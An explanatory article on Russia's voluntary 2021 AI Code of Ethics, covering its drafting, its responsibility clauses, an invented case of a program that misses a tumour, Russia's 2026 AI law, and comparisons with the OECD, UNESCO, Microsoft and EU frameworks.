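# Vladislav Shershulsky and Russia's AI Code of Ethics

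## Shershulsky's work and the drafting of the Code

Russia's AI Code of Ethics (the Code) is a voluntary document from October 2021 on how organisations should create, introduce and use artificial intelligence. AI Alliance Russia, an industry association, publishes the Code and describes it on its website, *AI Ethics Code*, as a non-binding set of principles and rules for civilian AI only. Developers can sign it, as can any organisation that makes heavy use of AI. Kommersant (2021), a Moscow business daily, counted about 20 countries with similar documents at the time, and 35 large companies worldwide with their own codes.

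Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning written norms that guide conduct but no court or regulator enforces. Much of the argument about the Code, before and after its launch, was over whether such norms are enough.

### Vladislav Shershulsky

Vladislav Shershulsky is described as a former director of technology programmes at Microsoft Russia who writes and speaks about AI ethics, mostly in Russian, and who took part in the working groups behind the Code. Web searches for Шершульский, Shershulsky and Shershulskiy found no page that names him, so his post and its dates, his part in the working groups, and any articles, talks or interviews are unconfirmed. His view on who should be held responsible when an AI system does harm is also unknown.

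He is also missing from publications that might have named a drafter. Kommersant quoted officials, executives and academics at length in its supplement but mentioned neither him nor Microsoft. The White Paper on AI ethics by Avakian, Byrdin and colleagues credits 32 contributors, including Sberbank managers, Yandex's director for AI development and the deputy chairman of a city court in the Amur region, but does not list Shershulsky. A 2021 report on digital ethics from RANEPA, the Russian presidential academy for public administration, does not name him among its authors or in its acknowledgements.

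The absence of Shershulsky's name from the White Paper's list of contributors and from Kommersant's coverage is not evidence that he had no part in drafting the Code. Several of the listed contributors hold posts in the Commission, which has overseen the Code since 2022, so the list shows who was active after the drafting and is a poor guide to who was active during it. Kommersant credited the drafting to organisations, not individuals. Someone from industry could have spent months in a working group without being named in either source. There are also no grounds for crediting Shershulsky with any of the text.

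### From the president's instruction to a signed text

Microsoft's part in the Russian debate is easier to follow, and it began before the Code was drafted. On 29 October 2019 Steve Crown, a Microsoft vice president and deputy general counsel, lectured on AI and human rights in Russia at the invitation of a foreign-policy think tank. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Expert Meeting with Microsoft Vice President Steve Crown* (2019) lists his themes: how people and automated systems can interact harmoniously, how to develop AI responsibly, and which ethical principles protect human rights. The short notice does not include his answers.

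A little over a year later the state took up the subject. On 8 December 2020 MGIMO, the university of the Russian Foreign Ministry, held a conference on the governance of AI. Sofia Zakharova, an official in the presidential directorate for information technology, said there that work on a Russian code of ethics was beginning on the president's instruction. According to MGIMO's published summary of the conference, *AI Global Dimension* (2021), she added that the work would rely on the professional community, and that Russia ran all its national AI processes openly, involving scientists, software companies and government agencies as much as possible.

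Ekaterina Lipova, the data protection officer of Microsoft's Russian subsidiary, also spoke that day. She discussed AI ethics and standardisation, the areas of AI that the company thought most promising, and ways to protect private data when organisations introduce AI. The summary does not connect her talk with the Code, and speaking at the event does not show that she or Microsoft helped draft it.

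By the spring, a draft was at least in progress. The Russian Internet Governance Forum's *RIGF* (2021) dates the forum's session on AI and ethics to 7 April 2021 and lists Elsa Ganeeva as Microsoft's speaker. She presented the AI principles that Microsoft had adopted five years earlier and stressed the need to check, case by case, that people put them into practice. Andrey Neznamov of Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that leads much of Russia's AI work, spoke in the same session. According to the Coordination Center for TLD .RU/.РФ's *World consensus essential for internet governance* (2021), he said that Sberbank was working with the AI Alliance on a single Russian code, and that self-regulation was "the most reasonable approach". By his count, about thirty major developers already had their own codes.

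The record ties Neznamov to the text more closely than any other individual. He spoke of the drafting in the first person while it was going on, and he later became chairman of the Commission and editor-in-chief of the White Paper. The involvement of Andrey Kuleshov of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) is less certain. He told the April session that a code should be human-centred and risk-oriented and should rest on commensurate liability, and all three ideas appear in the finished document. He may have helped to write it, but these could just as well have been common phrases at the time.

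Crown, Lipova and Ganeeva spoke for Microsoft or for themselves, so none of the views they expressed in these appearances can be attributed to Shershulsky.

The finished Code came out in late October 2021, less than eleven months after Zakharova's announcement, at a forum called "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: The Beginning of Trust". Kommersant named two drafters: the AI Alliance, which includes Sberbank, and the Analytical Center, a research body attached to the government. It named no ministry, but the plan for a code was part of the federal project "Artificial Intelligence", which the Ministry of Economic Development runs, and of the national AI strategy to 2030. HSE University, a Moscow research university, also says in the headline of its own news item that it took part in developing and signing the Code.

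Dmitry Chernyshenko, the deputy prime minister who presented the Code, told Kommersant that the text had gone through a broad expert discussion with developers, business, the authorities and public organisations before publication. He did not name the participants, so it is hard to tell how wide the group was. A Microsoft employee could have taken part, though no source shows that one did.

The drafters could build on similar rules at three Russian companies: Sberbank, Yandex (a search and technology company) and ABBYY (a maker of text-recognition software). Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director for AI development, explained why the Code includes a clause protecting the rights of each individual as well as the interests of people in general. Developers, he said, tune every AI system to make as few errors as possible overall. That is harmless in a music service, but not in a system that makes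 decisions that shape people's lives, especially when the company is a monopolist and those it treats badly have nowhere else to go. In such a case, Krainov argued, the company has to stop using the system even if it helps most users and wrongs only a small group.

But Krainov also wanted companies to weigh the risk of not using AI. He argued that many errors happen today because nobody can yet apply the technology where it would prevent them.

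Chernyshenko counted 25 signatories after the October forum and AI Journey, a conference that followed it. They include the telecoms operators Rostelecom and MTS, the nuclear corporation Rosatom, the property site CIAN and several universities, but not Microsoft. He expected about 100 by the end of the year. At least six of the 25 belonged to the AI Alliance, the association that had drafted the rules with the government's Analytical Center. In the same interview, Chernyshenko named these six as leading members: Yandex, MTS, Sber, VK, Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund. Their membership probably makes the rules more practical, since they knew what they could carry out, but it is also a reason to examine how strict the rules are.

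### The argument over soft law

The MGIMO AI Centre's *Траектории развития дискуссий об этике в области искусственного интеллекта*, a survey of how the debate on AI ethics has developed, reports that developers want a balanced approach that puts people at the centre but does not impose hard restrictions on the technology.

Defending the Code's voluntary form, Chernyshenko told Kommersant that ethics supplements legislation and technical standards and cannot replace them, but can lower the risk of mistakes where strict rules are not yet possible. He added that self-regulation lets people settle questions quickly in fields such as driverless transport and medicine. The risk of mistakes matters more with AI because one system can serve a very large number of people, so a single design error reaches all of them. Chernyshenko said the government did not plan to make the Code compulsory, at least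 until it saw direct risks that organisations would breach it.

One could object that the same fact about scale supports the opposite conclusion, because if one error reaches everybody, waiting for signs of trouble is very harmful.

Jan Kleijssen, a director at the Council of Europe, had made a more basic objection at the December 2020 conference, before there was a Russian text. According to MGIMO University's summary, he said that ethical standards for AI are not binding, that courts therefore do not use them to protect civil society, and that they give business no legal protection either. A company that fully complies with a voluntary code cannot count on that as a defence if somebody sues. The Council of Europe had therefore set up a committee, known as CAHAI, to prepare a legal instrument. When CAHAI later polled 260 experts from government, business and research, most of them wanted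 states to regulate AI more strictly and thought that the existing recommendations did not solve practical problems.

Ruslan Ibragimov, a vice president of MTS, partly answered Kleijssen. Russian law recognises established business custom as one of its sources. Ibragimov reasoned that the more companies sign the Code and apply it, the more confidently one can speak of such a custom, and so mass membership connects ethics to law. Because a custom is something that companies do, his argument depends on their applying the Code, and a long list of signatures would not by itself show that they do.

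Others in the industry disagreed about whether companies should be pushed to adopt the Code. Andrzej Arshavsky, who heads data analysis at the oil company Gazprom Neft, called signing a declaration and, "in a good sense", an advertising campaign. He wanted to let the Code operate in practice for a while and warned that compulsion would destroy what was good in it. Olga Minaeva of ABBYY thought sensitive fields needed more than voluntary adoption. For medicine, she proposed mandatory requirements, such as directing state companies to work only with AI developers who had adopted and followed the Code. The Code would remain formally voluntary, but developers who wanted state customers in medicine would have little choice but to adopt it.

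Participants at the forum also disagreed about small firms, which a code written largely by big ones may not reach. Yakov Somov, the director of the education company Lektorium, argued that start-ups should look for profit and a stable business model and leave ethics to larger players, because start-ups fit into production chains that corporations and the state control. Arshavsky replied that a company buying a product has to be sure it will do no harm, so a start-up needs to think about ethics from the beginning. Russian companies had no ethical requirements for developers at that point, but participants expected such requirements to become important in choosing suppliers. If they did, pressure from customers could achieve some of what Minaeva wanted state directives to achieve.

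One remaining problem was that principles are vague. Alexander Tormasov, rector of Innopolis University, wanted every claim that a technology is ethical to come with a series of tests. A lending algorithm, for example, would have to approve loans without regard to sex or nationality. He wanted different people to write and run the tests, and a special commission to judge whether the results were morally acceptable. Sergei Izrailit, a vice president of the Skolkovo innovation foundation, said that the Code takes a great deal of common sense to interpret and that its provisions need to become more concrete.

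The government, meanwhile, kept the option of binding regulation. A law in force since 2021 also allows it to run "regulatory sandboxes", which lift general rules in a limited area so that companies can try out new technology. Rustam Tikhonov, a department director at the Ministry of Economic Development, expected later regulation to vary with the danger involved, and compared a driverless quarry truck with a pilotless passenger aircraft. Kommersant reported that the state might make compliance with the Code a criterion for financial support to companies, which would not change the Code's legal status.

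## What the Code says about responsibility and how it is applied

The Code applies only to civil AI, and only to ethical questions that Russian law and technical regulation leave open. The full English text, *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*, covers the design, construction, trials, introduction and use of AI systems. Its AI Actors include developers, manufacturers, data suppliers, testers, customers, operators, and the people who write standards and regulations. Foreign companies are also included if their systems operate in Russia or affect people there.

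Under the scope rule, any binding rule that parliament passes overrides the Code on the same point. A later edition for international use, *AI Ethics Code*, keeps the same structure but refers to "national legislation" instead of Russian law and drops the mentions of Russia's national priorities.

### The main principles

The Code puts the human-centred approach first. AI Actors should value individual rights and freedoms most highly, and this is the central test of whether they behave ethically. The same clause lists other considerations, including preserving traditions and the foundations of nations and peoples, but gives no procedure for cases where a tradition conflicts with somebody's rights.

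Human autonomy means people's ability to decide for themselves. Developers should consider early whether a system could damage people's cognitive abilities, and should not build systems intended to do so.

The non-discrimination clause is narrow. It says AI Actors should check that their data and algorithms do not *intentionally* discriminate, but systems often become biased by accident, through their training data. For accidental bias, the Code only encourages the development of methods to find and prevent it. It also makes an exception for rules that openly treat groups of users differently. A lender that announced separate rules for different age groups could probably rely on this exception.

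Under the risk-based approach, the care an AI Actor takes should match the likelihood and possible scale of harm, in both the short and the long term. The Code recommends developing a method for assessing risk but contains no risk categories. The precaution clause calls for steps to prevent or limit morally unacceptable consequences that an AI Actor can reasonably foresee. Under a separate clause on avoidance of harm, nobody should use AI in order to harm people, property or the environment. Because that clause concerns purpose, an accident falls under the precaution clause instead, and only if an AI Actor could reasonably have foreseen it.

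Human oversight should be comprehensive, though its form depends on the system's purpose. It can include recording important human decisions and logging how the system runs. A person should be able to cancel the system's socially or legally significant decisions "where reasonably applicable".

The last of these principles is human responsibility. AI Actors should not hand moral choices over to a system or hold it responsible for the consequences of its decisions. A person must always be responsible for those consequences, but "person" includes a legal entity, so a company can be responsible without any individual being named.

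The English version of the Code uses "must" mostly for duties the law already imposes, such as those on personal data and general compliance with legislation. An exception is the clause on using a system only for its stated purpose. Elsewhere the wording is softer: AI Actors "should" or "are encouraged" to assess risks, tell users that they are dealing with AI, and give them credible information about a system's limits.

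### The clause on self-improving AI

Clause 2.9 is titled "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AISs" (AI systems). Recursive self-improvement means AI that builds better AI, which then does the same. This process appears only in the title. The text encourages AI Actors to work together to identify and verify ways of creating universal or "strong" AI, and to prevent the threats such systems may pose. Under the clause, the state should control the use of strong AI.

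The clause does not define strong AI, provide a test for recognising it or specify when a developer should stop or notify anybody. State control applies to *use*, although self-improvement would happen during development. Since a voluntary code cannot give the state new powers, the sentence about control is best read as a recommendation to legislators.

### Moral responsibility, legal liability and accountability

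Responsibility can mean three things here. Moral responsibility is being open to blame for what one did or failed to do. Legal liability is a court-enforceable duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty. Accountability to the Commission would mean having to explain one's conduct to it and accept its judgment.

The Code states a moral responsibility that already exists, since a careless developer would be to blame with or without signing it. It creates no legal liability, and its responsibility clause refers to whoever existing Russian law already recognises as answerable. A separate clause says that responsibility should correspond to the damage, the AI Actor's role and how much influence it actually had, which is a sensible way to divide blame but is not binding.

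The Code makes signatories accountable to the Commission in a limited way. They agree to follow the recommendations and appoint someone the Commission can contact. The text contains no sanctions and no procedure for expelling a signatory. But it allows others to consider membership and compliance when they grant support or do business with an AI Actor, so the pressure to comply comes from benefits a signatory might lose.

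### Joining, and the bodies around the Code

An organisation joins by sending a signed application to the Commission, which considers it and adds the organisation to a public register. The Code sets no entry test. The new signatory should then appoint an ethics officer, preferably at once and otherwise within two months. The officer is responsible for carrying out the Code, handles outside questions about it, and can set up an internal ethics commission for disputed cases. The Code gives the officer no power to stop a project and no protection if the employer dislikes their advice.

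The AI Alliance runs the Commission's secretariat. Its website, *AI Ethics Code*, lists 23 members of the Commission, including managers from Sberbank, Yandex, MTS and the telecoms operator Beeline, along with academics, lawyers and medical specialists. It lists none of them as representing a consumer or patient organisation. The Commission has issued recommendations on driverless cars, the transparency of algorithms and digital imitations of people. It also answers questions from the public, including whether people should always know that they are dealing with AI. The Commission says disclosure is desirable but should not be a universal requirement.

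Anyone can use a form on the site to report an unethical use of AI, and the Commission promises to review the report and reply. One of the Commission's working groups is responsible for assessing whether signatories comply. Its six members include the Commission's chairman, Neznamov, who is a manager at Sberbank and so helps to judge signatories other than his own employer.

The number of signatories has grown quickly, from "more than 900" in an earlier announcement to 1,294 in a copy of the site from 16 April 2026. But this growth is little evidence of how signatories behave. Shortly after the total passed 400, 423 organisations, about a third of the 2026 total, joined at a single technology congress. It is hard to believe that anybody looked closely at their AI systems before they joined.

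*The White Paper of ethics in the field of artificial intelligence* (2024) adds some of the detail the Code lacks. It covers 42 questions, including ones about driverless cars and emotional attachment to chatbots, and gives a short answer, recommendations and expert opinions for most of them. Its contributors present it as a starting point for discussion, so it binds signatories even less than the Code does.

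In its chapter on courts, for example, the White Paper accepts that AI could decide a small category of cases by itself, such as undisputed claims and minor civil suits on written evidence, if the law allows. But its recommendations call for a judge or another specialist to review and approve what the system proposes. To follow both, a court would have to treat the AI's "independent" decision as a draft.

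The newest body is the AI Ethics Advisory Council, which takes questions from the public about the moral side of technology and aims for harmony between progress and "the spiritual foundations of society". Of its 30 members, 22 also sit on the Commission and another is the Commission's executive secretary. Of the other seven, five have posts in Russian Orthodox institutions, one is a rabbi and one is a mufti. The Council therefore brings religious views into the discussion, but it is not an independent check on the Commission.

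### An invented example: the missed tumour

In this invented case, a hospital buys a program that looks for tumours in CT scans. The developer trained it on images from a data supplier, nearly all from new scanners, and an outside laboratory tested it. The hospital's scanner is old. The program marks a patient's scan as clear, the radiologist signs the report after a quick look, and nine months later another doctor finds a tumour that was visible all along.

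| AI Actor | Clauses | What they call for in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | 2.6 | Good-quality, representative images, lawfully obtained |
| Developer | 1.5, 2.3, 6.1 | Assess and monitor the risks, act on foreseeable harm, tell the hospital about the program's limits |
| Testing laboratory | 5.1 | Reliable figures and consistent methods of measurement |
| Hospital | 2.5, 3.1, 4.1 | Tell patients about the program, supervise it, use it only for its stated purpose |
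| Radiologist | 3.2, 5.2 | Keep the medical decision in human hands, maintain professional skill |

If the developer knew that the program did badly with old scanners and didn't disclose it, the developer ignored the Code's clauses on precaution and credible information. If it warned the hospital and the hospital went ahead anyway, the hospital used the program outside its stated purpose. A radiologist who accepted the program's answer without question handed over a decision that the Code reserves for people.

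Under the Code, the consequences in this case are very limited. The patient can write to the Commission, and the working group on compliance can look into the matter. The developer might lose some goodwill or state support, but the Code gives nobody the power to fine it, order the program's withdrawal or compensate the patient. If the developer never joined the Code, it did not promise to follow the recommendations.

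Compensation is a matter for ordinary law, which the White Paper helps explain. Under article 1068 of the Russian Civil Code, an employer is liable for harm caused by its employees, so the radiologist bears no personal civil liability. Under article 1096, whoever provided a defective service pays for the damage. If the program met all certification requirements and medical standards, the patient's claim is therefore against the hospital. One medical expert in the White Paper nevertheless says that the decision about a patient remains entirely the doctor's responsibility, whatever the AI suggested. That responsibility is moral, since the hospital pays the compensation.

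The developer's responsibility is less settled. The White Paper cites researchers from the United Arab Emirates and Egypt who consider it unfair to blame developers for errors they could not have foreseen. That argument would not excuse the developer in this example, who knew about the weakness and said nothing. The same expert points out that AI services directly involved in care need state registration as medical devices. The Code covers only what regulation leaves open, so it does not cover registration or much of what would matter most to the patient.

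### Binding rules in 2025 and 2026

For several years, Russia had no general AI law to fill this gap. It still lacked comprehensive rules when a working group of the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, took up the subject in spring 2025, according to Kesarev's *AI Regulation in Russia* (2025). A detailed draft followed on 18 March 2026.

That draft would have changed the hospital case considerably. *Закон об ИИ в России*, a law firm's guide to the proposal (BGP Litigation, 2026), describes liability for the developer, the operator, the owner of the service and the user. The first three would be liable for harm from defects they could have found with reasonable care, unless they had taken steps to prevent that harm. An operator that compensated a victim could recover the money from a developer at fault. If an autonomous decision affected people's rights, they could demand an explanation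 and a review involving a human. Officials could inspect operators and issue binding orders.

Most of this was removed before the vote. The president's council on civil legislation objected that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. The drafters then removed the provisions on liability, among others, and refocused the bill on supporting Russian developers, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Duma passed the bill on 8 July 2026. The president signed it later that month, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), and its main provisions took effect on 1 September.

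Russia now has a short, binding AI law of 13 articles (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*). The law concerns large foundation models, which are general-purpose systems with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). It creates two privileged categories, "sovereign" and "national" models, whose developers must be under Russian control. These models must comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", and they process users' requests in Russian-owned data centres inside the country. In return, their developers can receive state support. From March 2027, the government may also reserve certain uses for these models, with a transition period for some existing systems until September 2032.

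The specific duties fall on the developers of these two kinds of model. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) lists these as security measures, operating rules, and technical documentation good enough for others to judge whether the model is safe to use. These duties also start in March 2027. Labelling AI-made audio and video is a right of the user, not an obligation. Denuo notes that the law leaves out computer vision and other specialised systems, so it does not cover a narrow program that reads scans and would not help the invented patient.

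Critics noticed the gap at once. In *Госдума приняла закон об искусственном интеллекте*, a report in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Kulikov and Kapranov (2026) quote Roman Mezentsev, an independent expert on banking technology, who complained that the law declares a risk-based approach without categorizing risks or providing ways to handle them. He also wanted the law to settle who pays when a model's false answer causes damage, and to let a bank's client demand that a human reconsider an automated credit decision. Anton Nemkin, a Duma deputy, replied that parliament had deliberately kept the law free of excessive detail so that regulation could adapt, and that Russia must not lose the global technology race.

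### Does the Code favour industry?

Nemkin's defence closely resembles a motive that Papyshev and Yarime had attributed to the government four years earlier. For *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence* (2022), they interviewed 50 policymakers, company representatives and academics in Russia about how the country's approach to AI had developed. They concluded that large technology companies had strongly influenced it and saw a chance to escape oversight by getting concrete measures removed from the policy.

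Papyshev and Yarime call the result "regulatory gifting", meaning that the state favours an industry with lighter rules, in this case self-regulation that nobody can enforce. In their account, the government believed that putting local innovation ahead of consumer protection would benefit the public, and lighter rules for local firms were also part of a plan to protect the IT sector from sanctions. They do not accuse officials of corruption. They warn of ethics washing, in which a company uses ethical principles to look responsible without changing what it does.

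The Code's supporters have defended it in general terms and, as far as is known, have not responded to this study. The AI Alliance presents the Code as a way to reduce unethical uses of AI and to bring together the state, developers, researchers and the public. The Alliance says signatories take part on equal terms with leading companies and government agencies, and help write recommendations and collect good practice. Supporters also argued at the Code's launch that voluntary norms can work where strict rules are not yet possible.

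The text of the Code supports Papyshev and Yarime on enforcement. It has no penalties, and the Commission that oversees it includes managers from the companies it oversees. The 2026 law also fits their account. Deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko, who supervised the bill, told Kapranov and Samusenko (2026), in *Правительство внесло в Госдуму законопроект о поддержке нейросетей*, that its main task was to define AI in law and prioritize developing Russian technology. The law lets developers of sovereign and national models train them on openly available works without infringing copyright, and Denuo assumes they will not have to pay for this. That looks very much like a gift to the developers, though here the creators of those works bear the cost.

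The evidence on motive is weaker. Interviews are a good way to learn what insiders believe happened, but participants can overstate their own influence or that of their rivals. A draft with liability and inspections also complicates the story, because it got as far as publication in 2026 and the known objections to it came from the president's experts on civil law. Companies may also have lobbied against it, but the available accounts do not show that they did. Papyshev and Yarime claim only that the gift *can* harm the public, and interviews about how a policy was made could hardly establish more.

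Some evidence also favors the supporters. *Governing AI through interaction*, a later article, draws six case studies on subjects such as privacy, fairness and human oversight from fifty interviews in Russia, probably the same ones. It describes companies turning broad principles into working practices and plans. If that is right, an unenforceable norm can still influence engineers.

This falls well short of showing that the Code works. Those practices might have developed without it, and people involved in AI governance are not neutral judges of its success. Better evidence would be a published list of complaints and outcomes, or a case in which a signatory changed or withdrew a system because the Commission objected. The Commission already has a complaint form and a working group on compliance, so it could collect this evidence.

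## How the Code compares with other AI ethics frameworks

Like Russia's Code, Microsoft's six AI principles, the OECD's principles and UNESCO's recommendation are weakly enforced and rely on voluntary compliance. By contrast, the EU's AI Act is a law with fines, and the Council of Europe's convention is a treaty that will bind the states that ratify it, once it comes into force.

### The five documents

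Microsoft's *Putting principles into practice* sets out six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. In one example, Microsoft trained a loan-scoring model on a lender's own data. An audit before launch found that the model approved only men, because loan officers had favoured men in the past. The model would not have breached the Code's non-discrimination clause, because nobody had meant to discriminate.

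The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2019 and last revised it in 2024. Its five principles cover inclusive growth, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety, and accountability. Russia is not an OECD member, but it belongs to the G20, whose leaders welcomed in June 2019 principles drawn from the Recommendation. The Recommendation defines "AI actors" as those who play an active part in an AI system's life cycle, and the Code uses the term in a similar way.

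UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* in November 2021, about a month after the Code came out. The Recommendation's preamble recognises that AI affects "the human mind", and the Code's clause on cognitive abilities addresses the same concern. The Recommendation lists four values, beginning with human rights and dignity, and ten principles, including human oversight and "proportionality and do no harm".

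The AI Act aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights (Article 1, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). According to the European Commission's FAQ *Scope and objectives*, the Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and puts strict duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and adds no new duties for most other systems. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced.

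The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its convention grew out of work Kleijssen described at the 2020 conference. The Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

### Force, scope and responsibility

| Document | Binding? | What it covers | Who answers for harm | After a breach |
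|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | No | Civil AI only | A person, which can mean a company | Complaint to the Commission, no penalties |
| Microsoft | No, company policy | AI that Microsoft supplies or uses | The people who design and deploy the system | Internal oversight |
| OECD | No | AI in general, with no military exception | AI actors, according to their roles | No penalties, periodic reports on progress |
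| UNESCO | No | AI in general | Responsibility and accountability are a general principle | No penalties |
| EU AI Act | Yes | AI sold or used in the EU, unless exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Providers and deployers, each for their own duties | Fines, restrictions, withdrawal or recall |
| Council of Europe | Yes, for states that ratify, once in force | Public bodies and, in ways each state chooses, private ones, but not national defence | States | Legal remedies and international oversight |

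The OECD calls its recommendations a political commitment and expects governments to do their best to follow them. Joining the Code is a similar commitment, but made by companies instead of states. An OECD committee must report on progress by 2029 and at least every ten years after that, so a government that ignores the principles risks little more than an unfavorable report.

Microsoft has more direct control because it can tell its own engineers what to do. It recommends an internal review body that advises senior managers on sensitive cases, such as systems that could deny somebody healthcare or a job. The Code's ethics officers and optional internal commissions are similar and have the same flaw, since the organisation judges itself. Microsoft also considers new laws "indispensable", though no substitute for responsible conduct by companies and governments.

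The Code is not unusual in exempting military uses, since the AI Act and the convention have exemptions too. The Act's exemption is narrower than it looks, because it covers only systems used "exclusively" for such purposes. If a company sells an image-recognition program to both an army and a car maker, the civil version still has to meet the Act's rules. An article on Verfassungsblog, a blog about constitutional law, says that national security is hard to tell from public security in practice. Whether the exemption covers systems that watch crowds or borders is therefore open to dispute.

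The bigger difference is how precisely each document divides responsibility. The Code ties responsibility to each AI Actor's role but does not specify who should do what. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess each system before selling it, register it in a public database, report serious incidents and correct faults. A deployer (an organisation that uses the system) must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign a suitably equipped person to oversee it. These are mostly duties towards regulators, and a fine for breaching them does not compensate a patient. In the EU, as in Russia, compensation falls mainly under ordinary liability law.

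The Council of Europe convention is looser on companies because each state decides how to deal with private bodies, so developers could face quite different obligations in different countries. According to declarations attached to the convention, Norway will apply its principles and obligations directly to private bodies, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely mainly on the AI Act.

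The convention is also not yet binding. It has 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026. The encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* gives the threshold for entry into force as five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe member states.

### The AI Act in practice

The Act became law in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. The European Commission gained its main enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, by the Commission, lists the powers its AI Office now has over providers of the most advanced models. The Office can request information, demand access to a model to test it, require measures against risks, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also have a model restricted,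 withdrawn or recalled.

The AI Office prefers technical discussions with providers, which it has held since 2025, and will use its new powers only where these are not enough. That sounds closer to the Russian Commission's approach than the text of the Act would suggest, but the Office can still use those powers against a provider that refuses to cooperate.

Transparency rules also started to apply on 2 August. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026). National authorities enforce the rules for most systems, and the AI Office enforces them when the same company provides both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. Like the Code's Commission, the AI Office takes complaints from the public, but it also has a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies.

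The EU AI Act is already changing how companies work. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data and that Microsoft is changing its internal governance and risk management. A regulator now oversees some of the areas that Microsoft's voluntary principles covered.

The strictest part of the Act does not apply yet. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the new dates after an amendment in July: 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission had argued for more time partly because the standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child abuse material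 took effect on 2 December 2026.

The European Commission gives AI-based medical software as an example of a high-risk product. The high-risk rules would therefore probably not apply until August 2028 to a program that reads CT scans, like the one in the invented case of the missed tumour. For now, the Act would help a European patient in that case less than its reputation suggests.

### What "transparency" requires

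These frameworks all value transparency in some form, but they do not all require the same conduct. The differences are easier to see in the case of the missed tumour, in which the program fails on the hospital's old scanner.

Under the Code, the hospital should tell the patient about the program and the developer should disclose its limits, but neither has to explain how the program reached its answer.

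Microsoft's version is mainly about what the company calls "intelligibility", which means people can understand how a system reached a decision that greatly affects their lives. Microsoft recommends simpler models where they help, and it also wants organisations to be open about when, why and how they use AI. In the hospital, the radiologist would need to understand what the program looks for and where it tends to fail.

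The OECD principle would do more for the patient. It covers a general understanding of AI, awareness that one is dealing with it and, "where feasible and useful", plain information about the data and logic behind a result. It also calls for information that lets people challenge an output that harms them. A notice in the waiting room would satisfy the Code but not the OECD principle, because it wouldn't help the patient dispute the result.

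The AI Act splits transparency into separate legal duties. Under Article 50, providers must make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it. The radiologist uses the tumour program, which never interacts with the patient, so the duty to inform people would not apply to it.

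Once the high-risk rules begin, Article 13 would require the developer to give the deployer instructions that state the program's tested accuracy and any known circumstances likely to affect it. A developer who knew about the trouble with old scanners would have to include that. But the developer owes this duty to the hospital, and could meet it in full without the patient ever learning that a program had read the scan.

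The Code's Commission and EU law differ even on whether people must be told that they are talking to a machine. The Commission considers this only desirable, while the EU has legally required it since August, with limited exceptions. Two organisations could therefore both promise "transparency" and treat the same customer differently.

### The dispute over universal principles

If one word can describe such different conduct, agreement on principles may mean less than it seems to. Alexander Mikhailovsky and Elena Seredkina (2025) go further in *Political Philosophy of Technology and Responsible Innovation in a Multipolar World*, arguing that supposedly universal principles carry Western assumptions. Their article appeared in the philosophy journal of HSE University, where Mikhailovsky teaches. HSE says it helped develop the Code, so he has an institutional connection to it. Seredkina teaches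 at a technical university in Perm.

Mikhailovsky and Seredkina start from responsible innovation, a European approach in which researchers, companies, officials and the public consider a technology's effects together while it is still being developed. They argue that this presupposes a liberal democracy, with autonomous individuals, open debate and a public that takes part in decisions. This seems right as history, but an idea that began in one place can still be valid elsewhere. Responsible innovation is also much narrower than human rights. It was a theme of EU research funding, and the two philosophers note that it has almost disappeared from the legal texts of the EU's current programme. Even if responsible innovation turns out to be parochial, it does not follow that a rule against discrimination is parochial too.

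They then argue that other societies understand responsibility differently. China's 2021 ethical norms for AI include "harmony and friendliness", and in their account, Chinese scholars and experts act as moral representatives of the public in place of open debate. They connect responsibility in Russia with the common good and technological sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it depends on.

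It is unclear whose values these are. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina accept that Russian society takes practically no part in decisions about science and technology. Without public consultation, the values could just as well be the government's. They also find the ethical part of the Code brief and largely declarative, and suggest adding collective good, cultural identity and technological sovereignty, so part of the Russian ethic they describe is a proposal for the Code's future. The state has since moved in that direction with the law of July 2026, which requires "sovereign" and "national" models to respect traditional Russian values.

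Mikhailovsky and Seredkina also argue that attempts at a universal ethics have failed in practice. They cite a review of more than 200 AI ethics documents that found no global consensus. In a separate study of over 60 strategies and programmes, nearly 80% mentioned diversity and inclusion, but only about 20% had concrete ways to achieve them. The second finding could support the opposite conclusion, because governments and companies may fail to keep their promises for reasons unrelated to cultural difference, and the promises may need stronger enforcement.

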